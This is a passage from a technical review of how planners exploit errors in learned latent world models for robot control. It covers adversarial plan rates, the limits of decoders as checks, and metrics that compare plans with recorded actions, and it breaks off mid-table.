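| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
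| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Reacher, the one task here that is new, has a simulated arm that the planner moves by applying torques at its joints.

The rate varies widely across tasks, even for the same model and planner. With CEM, LeWM ranges from 7% on TwoRoom to 47% on Reacher, and DINO-WM ranges from 0% on Push-T and PointMaze to 52% on Wall. Thirty iterations of search do not ruin a plan unless the model has a suitable error for the search to find.

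Tian and colleagues set a cutoff between failure rates of 14% and 8% and say that the seven planners above it need repair. The cutoff is convenient, but the counts near it are small. Fifteen failures in 104 problems and fifteen in 178 are compatible with the same underlying rate, and zero failures in 46 does not rule out a true rate of around 6%. They repeated the test on ten of the combinations with separate problems and got the same two groups.

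The adversarial rate includes the effects of fluctuation between iterations as well as steady decline. A problem enters the denominator if any of 30 plans solves it, so a plan that drifts in and out of the success range counts as a loss if it happens to end outside. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one iteration, but only about 83 in its best single iteration and 58 in the last. The final plan failed 64 problems that an earlier plan had solved, while the net loss from the best iteration was about 25.

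Chance alone would not explain which plans fail, though. In every problem where a comparison was possible (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful plan. CEM had moved to a plan that was better by its own objective, rather than losing the successful one through poor sampling.

### Why the Wall plans went wrong

To see what CEM was selecting on, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so model error accounted for more than half of the predicted difference.

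This share plays the same role as σ_C²/s² in the normal example. If errors were independent of true costs, a share of 85% would mean that the errors' variance was less than a fifth of the true costs' variance. A share of 44% would mean that it was about 1.3 times the true costs' variance, slightly worse than the equal-variance case in the first table. Some decline is natural because the candidates become more alike as CEM narrows its distribution, so there are smaller real differences to select on.

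A share of 44% explains the growing over-optimism better than it explains the worse plans. As long as the share is positive, candidates with a lower predicted cost should still be somewhat better on average, as in the first example. For the true cost to rise, the relation between predicted and true cost has to reverse on some problems or at later iterations, or the mean of the elites has to be worse than the elites themselves. An average over problems at two iterations is not enough to tell which of these is the case.

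Tian and colleagues traced the error to faulty position labels in the released Wall data. The model had learned from these labels to predict only half of each movement, but its validation loss (its error on held-out recordings) had looked normal.

They corrected the position labels using the simulator, fine-tuned the model on the corrected data and ran the same planner again. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and the success rate of the final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Labels read from the frames, without the simulator, worked at least as well, with an adversarial rate of 3% and a success rate of 0.85. The extra training does not explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of only 0.42 with the original labels, compared with 0.84 with the corrected ones.

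The most striking decline in the experiment depended on a mistake in one dataset, and correcting it almost removed the problem without any change to the search, so 52% can't be treated as a typical rate for latent world models. Bad labels can't be assumed to explain the whole effect either, because LeWM has a rate of 47% on Reacher and 16% on Cube, and Tian and colleagues traced the cause only on Wall. They found that keeping actions within the range of the training data left the rate on Cube unchanged, so oversized actions don't explain the effect there.

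### The same divergence with a gradient planner

A planner that follows gradients does not have to wait until it draws a mispredicted plan. Since Ĉ = C + e, the direction in which it changes the actions is

−∇Ĉ = −∇C − ∇e

The first term lowers the true cost. The second makes the error more negative, so the model underestimates the cost by more. The planner will follow the slope of the error, which can be steep even when the error is small.

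Liu and colleagues measured the result on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze toward a goal image. Their world model has three levels, and the upper levels choose subgoals for the lowest. They saved 720 states at which the agent replans and optimized a plan from each for up to 90 gradient steps. They executed the plans from several stages of this optimization, starting each time from the same simulator state, and compared the predicted and actual distances to the subgoal in latent space.

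The actual distance was 25.3 before any gradient steps, 23.0 after 10, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. Over the same search, the gap between actual and predicted distance nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Almost all of the reduction in actual distance came in the first 10 steps, and the remaining 80 mainly lowered the predicted distance. The actual distance stalled without rising much, so this case is closer to the normal example than to Wall.

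In a second test, Liu and colleagues measured how well the model ranks different kinds of plan. At each of 300 states, they executed eight recorded action sequences, from similar situations in the training data, and eight plans from independent gradient searches.

| Candidates | Rank correlation of predicted and actual distance | Model picks the best of eight | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sequences | 0.41 | 27.0% | 1.9 |
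| Results of gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 17.4 |

A random choice would pick the best of eight 12.5% of the time. The model's rankings are rough but useful for recorded actions, and not useful for plans produced by gradient search. This may be partly because the search has already brought each plan close to the lowest predicted cost it could find, leaving the model little basis for ranking them. Accuracy measured on recorded actions is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the plans that the agent will execute.

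### Whether CEM is robust to model error

Tian and colleagues note that earlier papers on latent world models described CEM as comparatively robust to model error. They cite, among others, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which reports success rates for DINO-WM when the agent executes a single plan. CEM reached 78% on Push-T and 90% on PointMaze, while Adam, the better of two gradient methods, reached 54% and 24%.

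That comparison supports the word "comparatively", but it does not separate robustness from search quality. Gradient planners also fail without exploiting the model when they get stuck at poor solutions where no small change to the actions lowers the predicted cost. Parthasarathy and colleagues give this as one of two explanations for the planners' weak results.

On Wall, the table by Parthasarathy and colleagues lists 74% for CEM and 10% for Adam. The 74% is the rate Zhou and colleagues published for DINO-WM. Parthasarathy and colleagues could reproduce only 32% and printed the higher number with a note. Their 32% is much closer to the 39% that Tian and colleagues measured after 30 iterations, though the two groups may have used different search settings.

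Four pairs among the thirteen combinations differ only in the planner. CEM has a lower adversarial rate than MPPI on Wall with both models (52% against 68%, and 14% against 32%), and the two planners have nearly equal rates on Cube and TwoRoom. In Boney and colleagues' Half-cheetah experiments, CEM achieved a respectable return with continual replanning, while unregularized gradient planning failed completely. CEM seems to exploit model errors less than these alternatives, plausibly because it averages over many candidates and so gives little weight to an isolated error.

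Averaging helps less when the error covers a whole region of plans. The Wall model predicts the wrong scale for every movement, so the oversized plans it rates highly lie close together, and their average is also oversized. CEM's final plans on Wall failed on more than half of the problems it had already solved.

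## Why a learned decoder cannot confirm a plan

The oversized plans that CEM returns on Wall end at the goal in the model's prediction, so an image decoder applied to the last predicted latent state would probably show the agent at the goal. It is natural to treat that picture as a second opinion, because the planner never used the decoder and the decoder's training was separate. The argument against doing so has two premises:

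1. The decoder's only input is the predicted latent state ẑ_T.
2. The planner chose the actions because they bring ẑ_T close to z_g, the latent state of the goal image.

The decoded picture will therefore tend to show success whether or not the actions work. If ẑ_T is almost equal to z_g and the decoder D changes smoothly, then D(ẑ_T) is almost equal to D(z_g). The actions affect the picture only through ẑ_T, so a genuine plan and an adversarial plan with the same ẑ_T produce the same picture.

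Suppose that 39% of a planner's final plans work, as on Wall after 30 iterations, and that the decoder shows success for every plan that works and for 95% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, a picture of success raises the probability that the plan works from 39% to only 40%. If the decoder showed success for only half of the failing plans, the probability would rise to 56%. The picture's usefulness therefore depends on how often the decoder shows failure when a plan fails, which the decoder's accuracy on recorded frames does not measure.

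### Failures that a decoder can catch

A decoder can read every predicted state along the plan, not just the last one. The planner's cost covers only the last state, so optimization does less to make the earlier ones look right, and a decoded path that cuts through a wall is a good reason to reject the plan. But if the whole path looks plausible and the actions are too large for the predicted movement, the decoded images won't show the problem. Finding it requires comparing the actions with that movement, as the inverse-dynamics checks in a later section do.

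The planner may also leave some distance between ẑ_T and z_g. LeWM's cost sums squared differences over 192 numbers, so it can be small even when there is a real error in the few directions that represent position. A decoder trained to recover position would detect that error. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) plot a Push-T example with a region of small variations on an expert's action where the latent cost is low but the decoded final state doesn't match the goal.

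The best reply to this argument is to use a separately trained decoder. It will have errors too, but a planner that never used it has not searched for them. Such a decoder can catch any failure that leaves a trace in ẑ_T. However, separate training gives the decoder no new information about what the actions do. If the model predicts the wrong outcome and ẑ_T shows no trace of the error, the decoder can read ẑ_T correctly and still report an outcome that the actions would not produce.

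### How well the prediction separates good plans from bad

Tian and colleagues used Wall and Cube to test how many failures leave detectable signs. They took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and collected the plans from all later iterations. They then checked whether various scores could distinguish the plans that still worked from those that had turned adversarial.

Their measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

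| Score | Computed from | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | Prediction | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance to the nearest training example | Prediction | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | Prediction | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | Actions | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | Actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores in the first three rows are close to chance, and the third row somewhat overstates how well novelty scores work because it shows only the best one for each model. On Wall, the two action scores do better than anything computed from the prediction, as expected when the bad plans use oversized actions. On Cube, where oversized actions don't explain the failures, the action scores do little to identify the bad plans.

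The table doesn't include a decoder trained to judge success, so extending its results to decoders is an inference. A decoder might find a pattern that the novelty scores miss, but it would work from the same predicted states, and the nearest-neighbor result suggests that those states contain little to find. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real frame is.

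An adversarial plan ends in a realistic picture because the search's target, z_g, is the encoding of a real image. A search that gets close to z_g also gets close to the encodings of real frames. The predictor's training also pushes its outputs toward such encodings, whatever actions it receives. A person may therefore see nothing wrong with the plan's final picture, whereas the mosaic that a classifier labels a tabby cat looks wrong to a person.

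### A correct reading of a wrong prediction

A decoded success can be wrong for three reasons, which call for different remedies. In the simplest case, the predictor outputs a latent state with the agent at the goal, and the decoder renders that state correctly, but the real agent ends up somewhere else. A better decoder would only give a sharper picture of the same wrong outcome. The predicted end states on Wall and Cube look realistic, which suggests that most of the failures there are of this kind.

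Video models for robots can also produce convincing pictures from wrong predictions. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained world models on about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm, changing only the encoder and its matching decoder. Some encoders had been trained to reconstruct pixels and others to represent the content of a scene. In the decoded predictions, all the models kept the static background accurate but invented details of what the robot was handling. Models with pixel-trained encoders sometimes produced coherent frames that showed the wrong state for the task.

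When Nilaksh and colleagues enlarged the predictor, one pixel-trained model became the best of the large models on a standard measure of image realism. They also used CEM to search for the actions that lead from one recorded frame to the next, and compared these with the recorded actions. On this test, the same model did worse than every large model with a content-trained encoder.

### Misreading an unfamiliar latent state

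A decoder usually learns from encodings of real frames, but checking a plan means using it on the predictor's outputs. If these differ from anything in its training data, the decoder may produce a picture that resembles its training frames but doesn't correspond to what the model predicted. Planning makes this more likely. Parthasarathy and colleagues point out that optimized action sequences can drive a world model into parts of the latent space that it rarely or never encountered in training.

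Nilaksh and colleagues trained classifiers to decide from a sequence of latent states whether a robot had completed its task, using a dataset in which one outcome was about twice as common as the other. With one encoder, accuracy fell from 0.905 on encodings of real videos to 0.789 on the world model's predictions. With another, it fell from 0.903 to 0.823. If the test data have the same two-to-one split, always guessing the more common outcome would score about 0.67, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing with the first encoder and about a third with the second.

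Some of that loss may come from wrong predictions rather than from the classifier. One way to tell prediction errors from decoding errors is to look up the recorded frame whose encoding is nearest to the predicted state, as Tian and colleagues do to illustrate their plans. If the decoder's picture shows something different from that frame, the decoder is probably at fault.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) gives a cleaner measurement on TwoRoom. Singh trained a small network on real frames to estimate how many steps separate two states, then replaced one of the two real states with the world model's prediction of it. With the released LeWM weights, the average error rose by 74%, from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. With weights from a later reproduction of LeWM, whose one-step predictions are more accurate, it rose by only 3%. Training the network on predicted states as well as real ones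 reduced the increase with the released weights from 74% to 11%.

So a decoder can be reliable on one set of weights and unreliable on another for the same task. These predictions followed recorded actions, whereas a planner's actions might take the model further from familiar states or, as on Wall and Cube, end in states that look ordinary.

### A decoder inside the planning objective

If a decoder can catch some bad plans, one might add its judgment to the cost so that the planner avoids them. Pham and Bera do this in a planner called LEAP, which works with the released LeWM weights. Their decoder converts a latent state into a short list of numbers, such as positions, that describes the scene. They trained it on 9,000 encoded frames and their true descriptions. LEAP then minimizes

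E(a) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖² + 10 · E_dec(a)

where E_dec is the average squared difference between the decoded description and the goal's description over the last two predicted states. Neither term can be negative, so a low total requires the prediction to match the goal both in latent space and after decoding.

They motivate this by analyzing the training data's support, meaning the range of action sequences and predicted paths that the data cover. Minimizing the distance to z_g does not require a plan to stay within either range, so the planner can prefer a plan outside the data to a recorded one because its predicted cost is lower. In one Push-T search, CEM reached a latent cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's actions, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. This example shows that the plan departed from the data, but not necessarily that it failed, since a plan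 can differ from the expert's and still work.

The decoder term does not solve the problem that the analysis describes. Pham and Bera say that it does not force the predicted path to stay within the data and that neither term limits the size of the actions. LEAP separately clips the optimized actions to the permitted range. Pham and Bera do not claim that any of this guarantees that a plan stays within the data.

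With 100 trials on each of four tasks, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials and CEM in 77.5%, with almost the same planning time. But besides the decoder, the planners differ in that LEAP uses gradients and starts from the output of a network trained to imitate expert actions. A comparison with 50 trials per task tests these differences separately.

| Planner and cost | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom | Mean |
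|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, latent distance | 92% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 77.0% |
| LEAP, latent distance only | 90% | 94% | 86% | 94% | 91.0% |
| LEAP, decoder term only | 34% | 56% | 22% | 96% | 52.0% |
| LEAP, both terms | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 96.5% |

Of the 19.5 points between CEM and the full planner, 14 come from changes unrelated to the decoder. The decoder term adds the other 5.5, or 11 more successes in 200 trials. This may overstate its benefit, because Pham and Bera chose its weight of 10 using 50-trial comparisons of this kind, and picking the best of several noisy results is subject to the optimizer's curse, just as picking a plan is. With weights of 1 and 3, the mean success rates were 88.5% and 89.0%, both lower than with no decoder term.

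The planner that used only the decoder term did badly on every task except TwoRoom. The search may have exploited the decoder by finding actions that produce a good decoded description but a bad outcome. The optimizer getting stuck would also explain the poor results, so the success rates alone don't show that the search exploited the decoder.

Once the decoder is part of the cost, its output is no longer independent evidence, even in the limited sense discussed above. Pham and Bera report that adding the decoder term reduced the first plan's decoded error by 6.7% on average and lowered it on 89% of starts, which they take as evidence of better agreement with the goal. But LEAP had just optimized against the same decoder used to measure the error, and a planner can be expected to reduce a quantity it minimizes, so the executed success rate is better evidence.

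A combined cost makes exploitation harder when an error affects the two terms differently, because a bad plan has to score well on both. But if the predictor outputs a normal latent state at the goal for actions that lead elsewhere, that state satisfies both terms. The error on Wall is of this kind, so a decoder term would probably not have fixed it.

### Latent states that no action produces

So far, the planner has searched over actions, so every predicted state was at least the model's answer to some action. Some planners search over the latent states directly. They treat the states s_1, s_2 and so on as free variables alongside the actions, and minimize

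Σ_t ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖², with s_0 at the start and s_T = z_g

where F is the predictor. The sum is zero when each state follows from the one before it. The last state is the goal by definition, so a decoder would show success before the search had even begun.

Whether the plan works then depends on whether each state can really follow from the one before it, and a search can exploit the model here too. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) took states far from the goal and changed each one slightly to bring the model's next prediction closer to the goal. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step with an action of zero, which no agent can do. Each altered state was so close to the original that it would be hard to tell them apart by distance. In other searches, the optimized states passed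 straight through a barrier.

Simply ignoring the direction that causes the trouble can produce plans that are impossible even under the model. Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable objective is insensitive to how predictions change with the input state, some of its minimizers must be such plans. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (2021) deliberately lets plans break the dynamics during the search, because this makes distant goals easier to find. For example, a stick may fly through the air with nothing moving it, but the finished plan has to be one that the agent can carry out.

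### Codes that no action produces

A related risk arises when the planner searches over codes that stand for actions. Researchers can learn such codes from video with no record of actions. One network compares consecutive frames and produces a code for what changed, and a second network predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The codes therefore represent changes in the scene, whether or not a robot could cause them.

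Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained a model like this on a very large collection of online videos. Its codes could represent a person walking into the room, which no robot command can cause, and the same code could be applied to a different video. A model trained only on DROID's robot recordings, when given a video of a person entering, instead predicted a robot arm appearing in the scene, which no robot command can cause either.

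Suppose a planner searches over these codes for a way to move a cup across a table. The code with the best predicted score might represent a person walking in and moving it. The decoded video would show the cup in the right place, but the robot could not make that happen. An action decoder does not solve the problem, because it will output a command for any code it receives.

This example is inferred, not a measured failure. Garrido and colleagues avoided the risk by training a network to map real actions to codes instead of codes to actions. CEM then searched over real robot actions, so every code it tried came from a command the robot could execute. They call planning directly over such codes an open problem, and *Olaf-World* (2026), which also learns codes from video, leaves it as a next step. Garrido and colleagues found that when the codes had room for a lot of detail, randomly sampled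 codes looked clearly different from those inferred from real videos. A planner that samples codes could therefore easily pick ones unlike any the model saw in training.

Even if a code represents a possible change, it may not determine which command would produce that change. *LeFlow* (2026) plans a path of latent states and then recovers the actions with a separate network. It notes that such a path specifies where the agent should be but not how to get there. According to the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), the same visual change can correspond to several robot actions, and camera motion or hidden contact can make a code ambiguous.

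Codes learned from recorded actions can mix the effect of an action with luck. In *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (2022), a code represents which of several possible futures follows from the current state. If the environment is partly random, two recorded futures may differ because of luck, so a planner that selects the better code may be selecting a lucky outcome when it controls only the action. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) separates the two. Its planner first chooses a code for the action, then samples further codes for what might happen next.

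### Accurate decoding and correct ranking

CEM ranks plans by their cost alone, so information that a decoder can recover from a latent state affects the choice of plan only if the cost reflects it. People sometimes cite accurate decoding as evidence that a world model is fit for planning. If a simple probe can recover the agent's position, the model must represent position, but the cost may still not reflect it.

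In Singh's experiments on TwoRoom, a linear probe recovered position almost perfectly from the reproduced LeWM, with an R² of 0.992, but the squared latent distance that CEM minimizes had a correlation of only 0.43 with the true distance. The latent distance stopped rising at a true distance of about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so the planner could reduce it by moving away from a distant goal.

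He then changed only the cost function. For goals 100 steps away, success rose from 26% to 88% when CEM minimized the distance between decoded positions, and to 98% when it minimized a network's estimate of the number of steps between two states. The network's estimates tracked physical distance less closely than the position probe did, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.99. But its estimates were about 24% higher for pairs of states on opposite sides of the wall, where the agent has to detour through the door.

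The results also show that putting a decoder in the cost can help a lot when the original cost is poor. On the released LeWM weights, decoded position reached 70% and the step estimate 34%, compared with 14% for the original cost. The two new costs ranked in the opposite order on the other weights, and Singh attributes the reversal to the step-estimating network's errors on predicted states. The results come from one simple environment, with one training run for each set of weights.

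Decoding actions accurately doesn't guarantee successful planning either. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compared two ways of training an encoder. Both made actions about equally easy to recover from the change between latent states, but one led to lower planning success on Push-T.

A high success rate can also hide a poor ranking of candidate plans. Zhang and Li found that planning on PointMaze succeeded in 91% of episodes, although the best-scored candidate at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. They credit the wider search and replanning for much of this, so they recommend measuring separately how well the cost selects actions and how often the agent reaches the goal.

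## Measuring a plan's distance from recorded actions

A recording contains both a sequence of actions that somebody carried out and its real result. Neither the world model nor a decoder can supply this. The following test uses recordings to check plans.

1. Choose a recording in which the agent reached its goal.
2. Give the planner the first frame as the start image and the last frame as the goal image, without the actions in between.
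3. Let the planner search for actions that lead from one image to the other.
4. Compare the plan with the recorded actions.

The recorded actions work, so a plan that matches them closely will probably work too. If a plan differs a lot from them, they don't provide evidence that it will work. This comparison doesn't require a robot or a simulator, so researchers can use it on the DROID dataset.

A plan's distance from the recorded actions can also reveal problems that aren't visible in decoded images. Terver and colleagues found an error in the training code of V-JEPA 2-AC, corrected it and retrained the model. Planning with the public version produced actions much further from the recorded ones than planning with the retrained version did, although the two versions' decoded predictions looked very similar.

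### When the model prefers the plan to the recording

The model can score the recorded actions just as it scores any other sequence. Call the recorded actions ã and the plan a. Since the goal image is the last frame of the recording, the recorded actions lead to exactly the latent state z_g, and their true cost in latent space is zero:

C(ã) = 0 ≤ C(a)

A plan can match the recording on this measure but can't do better. The predicted cost of the recorded actions, Ĉ(ã) = ‖ẑ_T(ã) − z_g‖², is therefore entirely prediction error. If the planner returns a plan with Ĉ(a) < Ĉ(ã), the plan's lower predicted cost can't reflect a real advantage over the recording.

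A search through thousands of sequences will usually find one with a lower predicted cost than the recording, because nobody chose the recording for its score in the model. This is often harmless, and the plan may end so close to the goal that the difference doesn't matter. A lower predicted cost becomes a warning sign of exploitation when the plan is also far from the recorded actions, because the predicted cost then depends on actions whose result nobody has observed. Pham and Bera's Push-T search fits this pattern, because CEM reached a lower latent cost than the expert and its largest action was more than twice the size of the expert's.

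There are four possible combinations of predicted cost and distance.

| | Plan close to the recorded actions | Plan far from the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost lower than the recording's | The plan probably works, unless the task needs great precision | The planner may have exploited the model, or found another valid route |
| Predicted cost higher than the recording's | The search came close to a known solution but stopped short of it | The search probably failed, for example by getting stuck at a poor solution |

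When the plan's predicted cost is higher than the recording's, the recording itself proves that the search missed a better-scoring sequence.

A plan can also have a low predicted cost and be far from the recorded actions even when the planner has not found a particular error in the model. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several latent world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. They first trained an ordinary LeWM on DROID, where the scene changes from clip to clip. The background was easier to predict than the arm, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the arm. Plans made with this model were no closer to the recorded actions than keeping the arm still.

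If the latent state doesn't represent the arm, the model will probably predict that almost every action sequence ends near the goal. This resembles the learned VizDoom game in which the monsters never fired. An evaluator could detect the problem by computing the predicted cost of doing nothing, which would be about as low as the plan's.

### Formulas for the distance

The simplest measure compares the plan and the recording one action at a time. If a_tj is the planned action at step t in dimension j and ã_tj is the recorded one, the mean L1 action error over T steps and d dimensions is

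E = (1 / Td) · Σ_t Σ_j |a_tj − ã_tj|

On DROID, an action has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it closes. Terver and colleagues found that the error between planned and recorded actions over all seven numbers rose during training, even in an example where only the fully trained model correctly planned to approach a box. Most of the error came from the orientation and gripper closure, so they kept only the three position numbers. The resulting measure follows the arm's movement better but no longer reflects whether the gripper closes.

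They convert the error into an Action Score, for which higher is better:

S = 800 · (0.1 − E) if E < 0.1, and 0 otherwise

A perfect match scores 80, and any error of 0.1 or more scores zero. On 16 videos of a real Franka arm filmed for the study, CEM scored 48.2 with JEPA-WM, 42.9 with the retrained V-JEPA 2-AC and 39.4 with DINO-WM. If few plans scored zero, these scores correspond to average errors of about 0.040, 0.046 and 0.051. The score doesn't measure how bad the worst plans are. Two gradient planners scored 0.0 with all three models, which shows only that their errors were at least 0.1.

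A planner can score well above zero without doing anything useful. If the recorded position changes averaged 0.04 in each dimension, a planner that never moved the arm would score 48. *CAPE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopted the Action Score to test another latent world model on DROID, added a baseline that always outputs zero actions, and measured success separately by running the planner in a simulator.

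The planner's settings also affect the score. Terver and colleagues limit the length of each sampled position change to 0.1 because the planned actions otherwise drift further from the recorded ones. An arm moves further in a second than in a quarter of a second, so errors per action are comparable only between models whose steps last equally long. According to Zhang and colleagues, DROID's video files are labeled with the wrong frame rate, so the loader used for JEPA-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC reads one frame per second when set to four.

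Net displacement error adds up all the actions before comparing them:

N_j = |Σ_t a_tj − Σ_t ã_tj|

The difference in net displacement measures how far apart the planned and recorded paths end in each dimension and ignores everything in between. It is not entirely clear which error the published Action Scores use, because Terver and colleagues describe an L1 error between planned and recorded actions, while Zhang and colleagues describe the error in that earlier work as a difference in net displacement.

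Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called Fréchet fidelity to compare whole paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and each may stop or change speed but not turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. The discrete version lets them stand only at the listed points of each path.

Let p be the path that the planned actions trace from the start, p̃ the recorded path and **0** the path of an arm that doesn't move. With d_F for the discrete Fréchet distance in meters, the fidelity is

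F = [d_F(**0**, p̃) − d_F(p, p̃)] / d_F(**0**, p̃)

The distance from an arm that doesn't move is simply the furthest the recorded gripper gets from its starting point. Calling this R gives

F = 1 − d_F(p, p̃) / R

The recorded path scores 100%, an arm that stays still scores 0%, and a plan that strays further than R from the recorded path scores below zero. The score uses the largest gap between the plan and the recorded path, so one large deviation can determine the whole score.

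Zhang and colleagues built a DROID test around this measure, using 16 pick-and-place clips that they removed from the training data. Each clip lasts about 7.2 seconds, or 36 actions at five frames per second, and the planner chooses all 36 from a single start image and a goal image. The researchers centered each clip on the moment the gripper closes because the arm has to go down to the object before moving toward the goal, and a planner that heads straight for the goal misses this detour. They also found that the Fréchet distance agreed with dynamic time warping, another way of aligning two paths, and with a score that treats reaching and carrying separately.

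### A plan that passes above the object

Suppose an expert picks up an object and puts it down at a goal. Positions are given as (horizontal position, height) in meters. The gripper starts at (0, 0), goes down to the object at (0.15, −0.2), and carries it up to the goal at (0.3, 0). The planner instead returns a straight path from the start to the goal through (0.15, 0).

The straight path ends exactly at the goal, so its net displacement error is zero. But the gripper passes 20 centimeters above the object and carries nothing.

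The expert's lowest point is 0.20 meters from the nearest point on the plan, (0.15, 0), and both end points match exactly, so the Fréchet distance is 0.20 meters. The expert's gripper gets at most 0.30 meters from the start, so the fidelity is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30, or 33%.

The table compares this plan with three others.

| Plan | Mean L1 action error | Net displacement error | Fréchet distance | Fréchet fidelity |
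|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 33% |
| The expert's two actions in reverse order | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 17% |
| To the object, then back to the start | 0.075 | 0.30 horizontally | 0.30 | 0% |
| No movement | 0.175 | 0.30 horizontally | 0.30 | 0% |

The best plan depends on the measure. The plan that returns to the start has the lowest L1 error because one of its two actions matches the expert's exactly. Its fidelity is zero because it ends 0.30 meters from the expert's endpoint. The reversed actions have a larger L1 error than no movement, although they take the gripper to the goal.

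The choice of error can change a plan's Action Score from the minimum to the maximum. The straight plan scores 0 with the mean L1 error of 0.10 and 80 with the net displacement error.

The two measures also treat timing differently. Because the Fréchet distance allows pauses, a plan that waits before tracing the expert's path can still score 100%. The L1 error compares the actions at each step, so it penalizes the delay throughout the movement.

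None of these measures uses predicted cost. If the model wrongly predicts that the straight plan brings the object along, the predicted final state will have the object at the goal, and the plan will have a low predicted cost. The plan is then adversarial, and the only sign of this in the offline test is its distance from the recorded path.

### Recovering actions from their outcome

A plan can differ from the recorded actions because there are several good ways to reach the goal. Using a short segment of the recording reduces this ambiguity. Nilaksh and colleagues take a transition of one or four steps from a robot recording and encode its final frame. The cross-entropy method (CEM) then searches for actions whose predicted latent state best matches that encoding. The CEM error is the difference between these actions and the recorded ones.

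Over a single step, few different actions should produce the same change, so a large error between the planned and recorded actions is unlikely to mean that the plan found another way to reach the same state. The error is harder to interpret over four steps, because a larger movement early on can make up for a smaller one later.

Nilaksh and colleagues applied the test to the world models they had trained with different encoders. The table gives the results for their smallest models. The first three encoders are pixel-trained, and the other three are content-trained.

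| Encoder | CEM error, one step | CEM error, four steps | Policy success inside the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.111 | 0.612 | 16.9% |
| VA-VAE | 0.097 | 0.543 | 17.5% |
| Cosmos | 0.112 | 0.661 | 24.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.084 | 0.424 | 34.4% |
| Web-DINO | 0.090 | 0.474 | 21.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.082 | 0.523 | 32.5% |

The three content-trained encoders have the lowest errors at both lengths. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the published robot policy OpenVLA acted inside each world model and two vision-language models judged the generated videos. Nobody executed the policy's actions on a robot for this comparison, so the column gives rates of imagined success, which can't show whether a low CEM error leads to real success.

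CEM error can also rise while policy success improves. Nilaksh and colleagues compressed the content-trained latent states to 96 numbers per image patch. With V-JEPA 2.1, this raised the four-step CEM error from 0.424 to 0.548, but policy success rose slightly, from 34.4% to 36.2%. The pattern was the same for the other two encoders. Nilaksh and colleagues think compression makes the videos easier to generate but loses detail about the actions.

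A high CEM error may come from the model or from the search. As with whole plans, comparing the predicted costs of the recovered and recorded actions helps show which. But the test covers only short recorded transitions, so a model that passes it may still lead a planner to a bad plan when the goal is distant.

### Plans that are far from the recording and still work

In an open room, going right and then up leads to the same place as going up and then right, so a plan can differ from the recorded actions and still reach the goal. A person steering a robot by remote control may also hesitate or take a roundabout way, and a planner that avoids this will get a worse distance score for a better plan. Evaluations of self-driving cars have the same problem when they compare a planned path with the one a driver happened to take.

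Terver and colleagues' results suggest that a planner can move away from recorded actions without becoming less successful. They trained models on DROID, then measured the Action Score on their own videos of a real arm and executed success in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. In the Reach task, the gripper must get close to an object, and in the Place task, it must bring an object to a target position.

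Besides CEM, they also planned with the gradient method Adam and with an optimizer from the Nevergrad software library, which explores more widely and settles more slowly than CEM.

| World model | Planner | Action Score on real videos | Reach success in RoboCasa | Place success in RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM | CEM | 48.2 | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| JEPA-WM | Nevergrad | 39.9 | 30.5% | 36.9% |
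| JEPA-WM | Adam | 0.0 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| DINO-WM | CEM | 39.4 | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| DINO-WM | Nevergrad | 36.0 | 25.8% | 27.1% |
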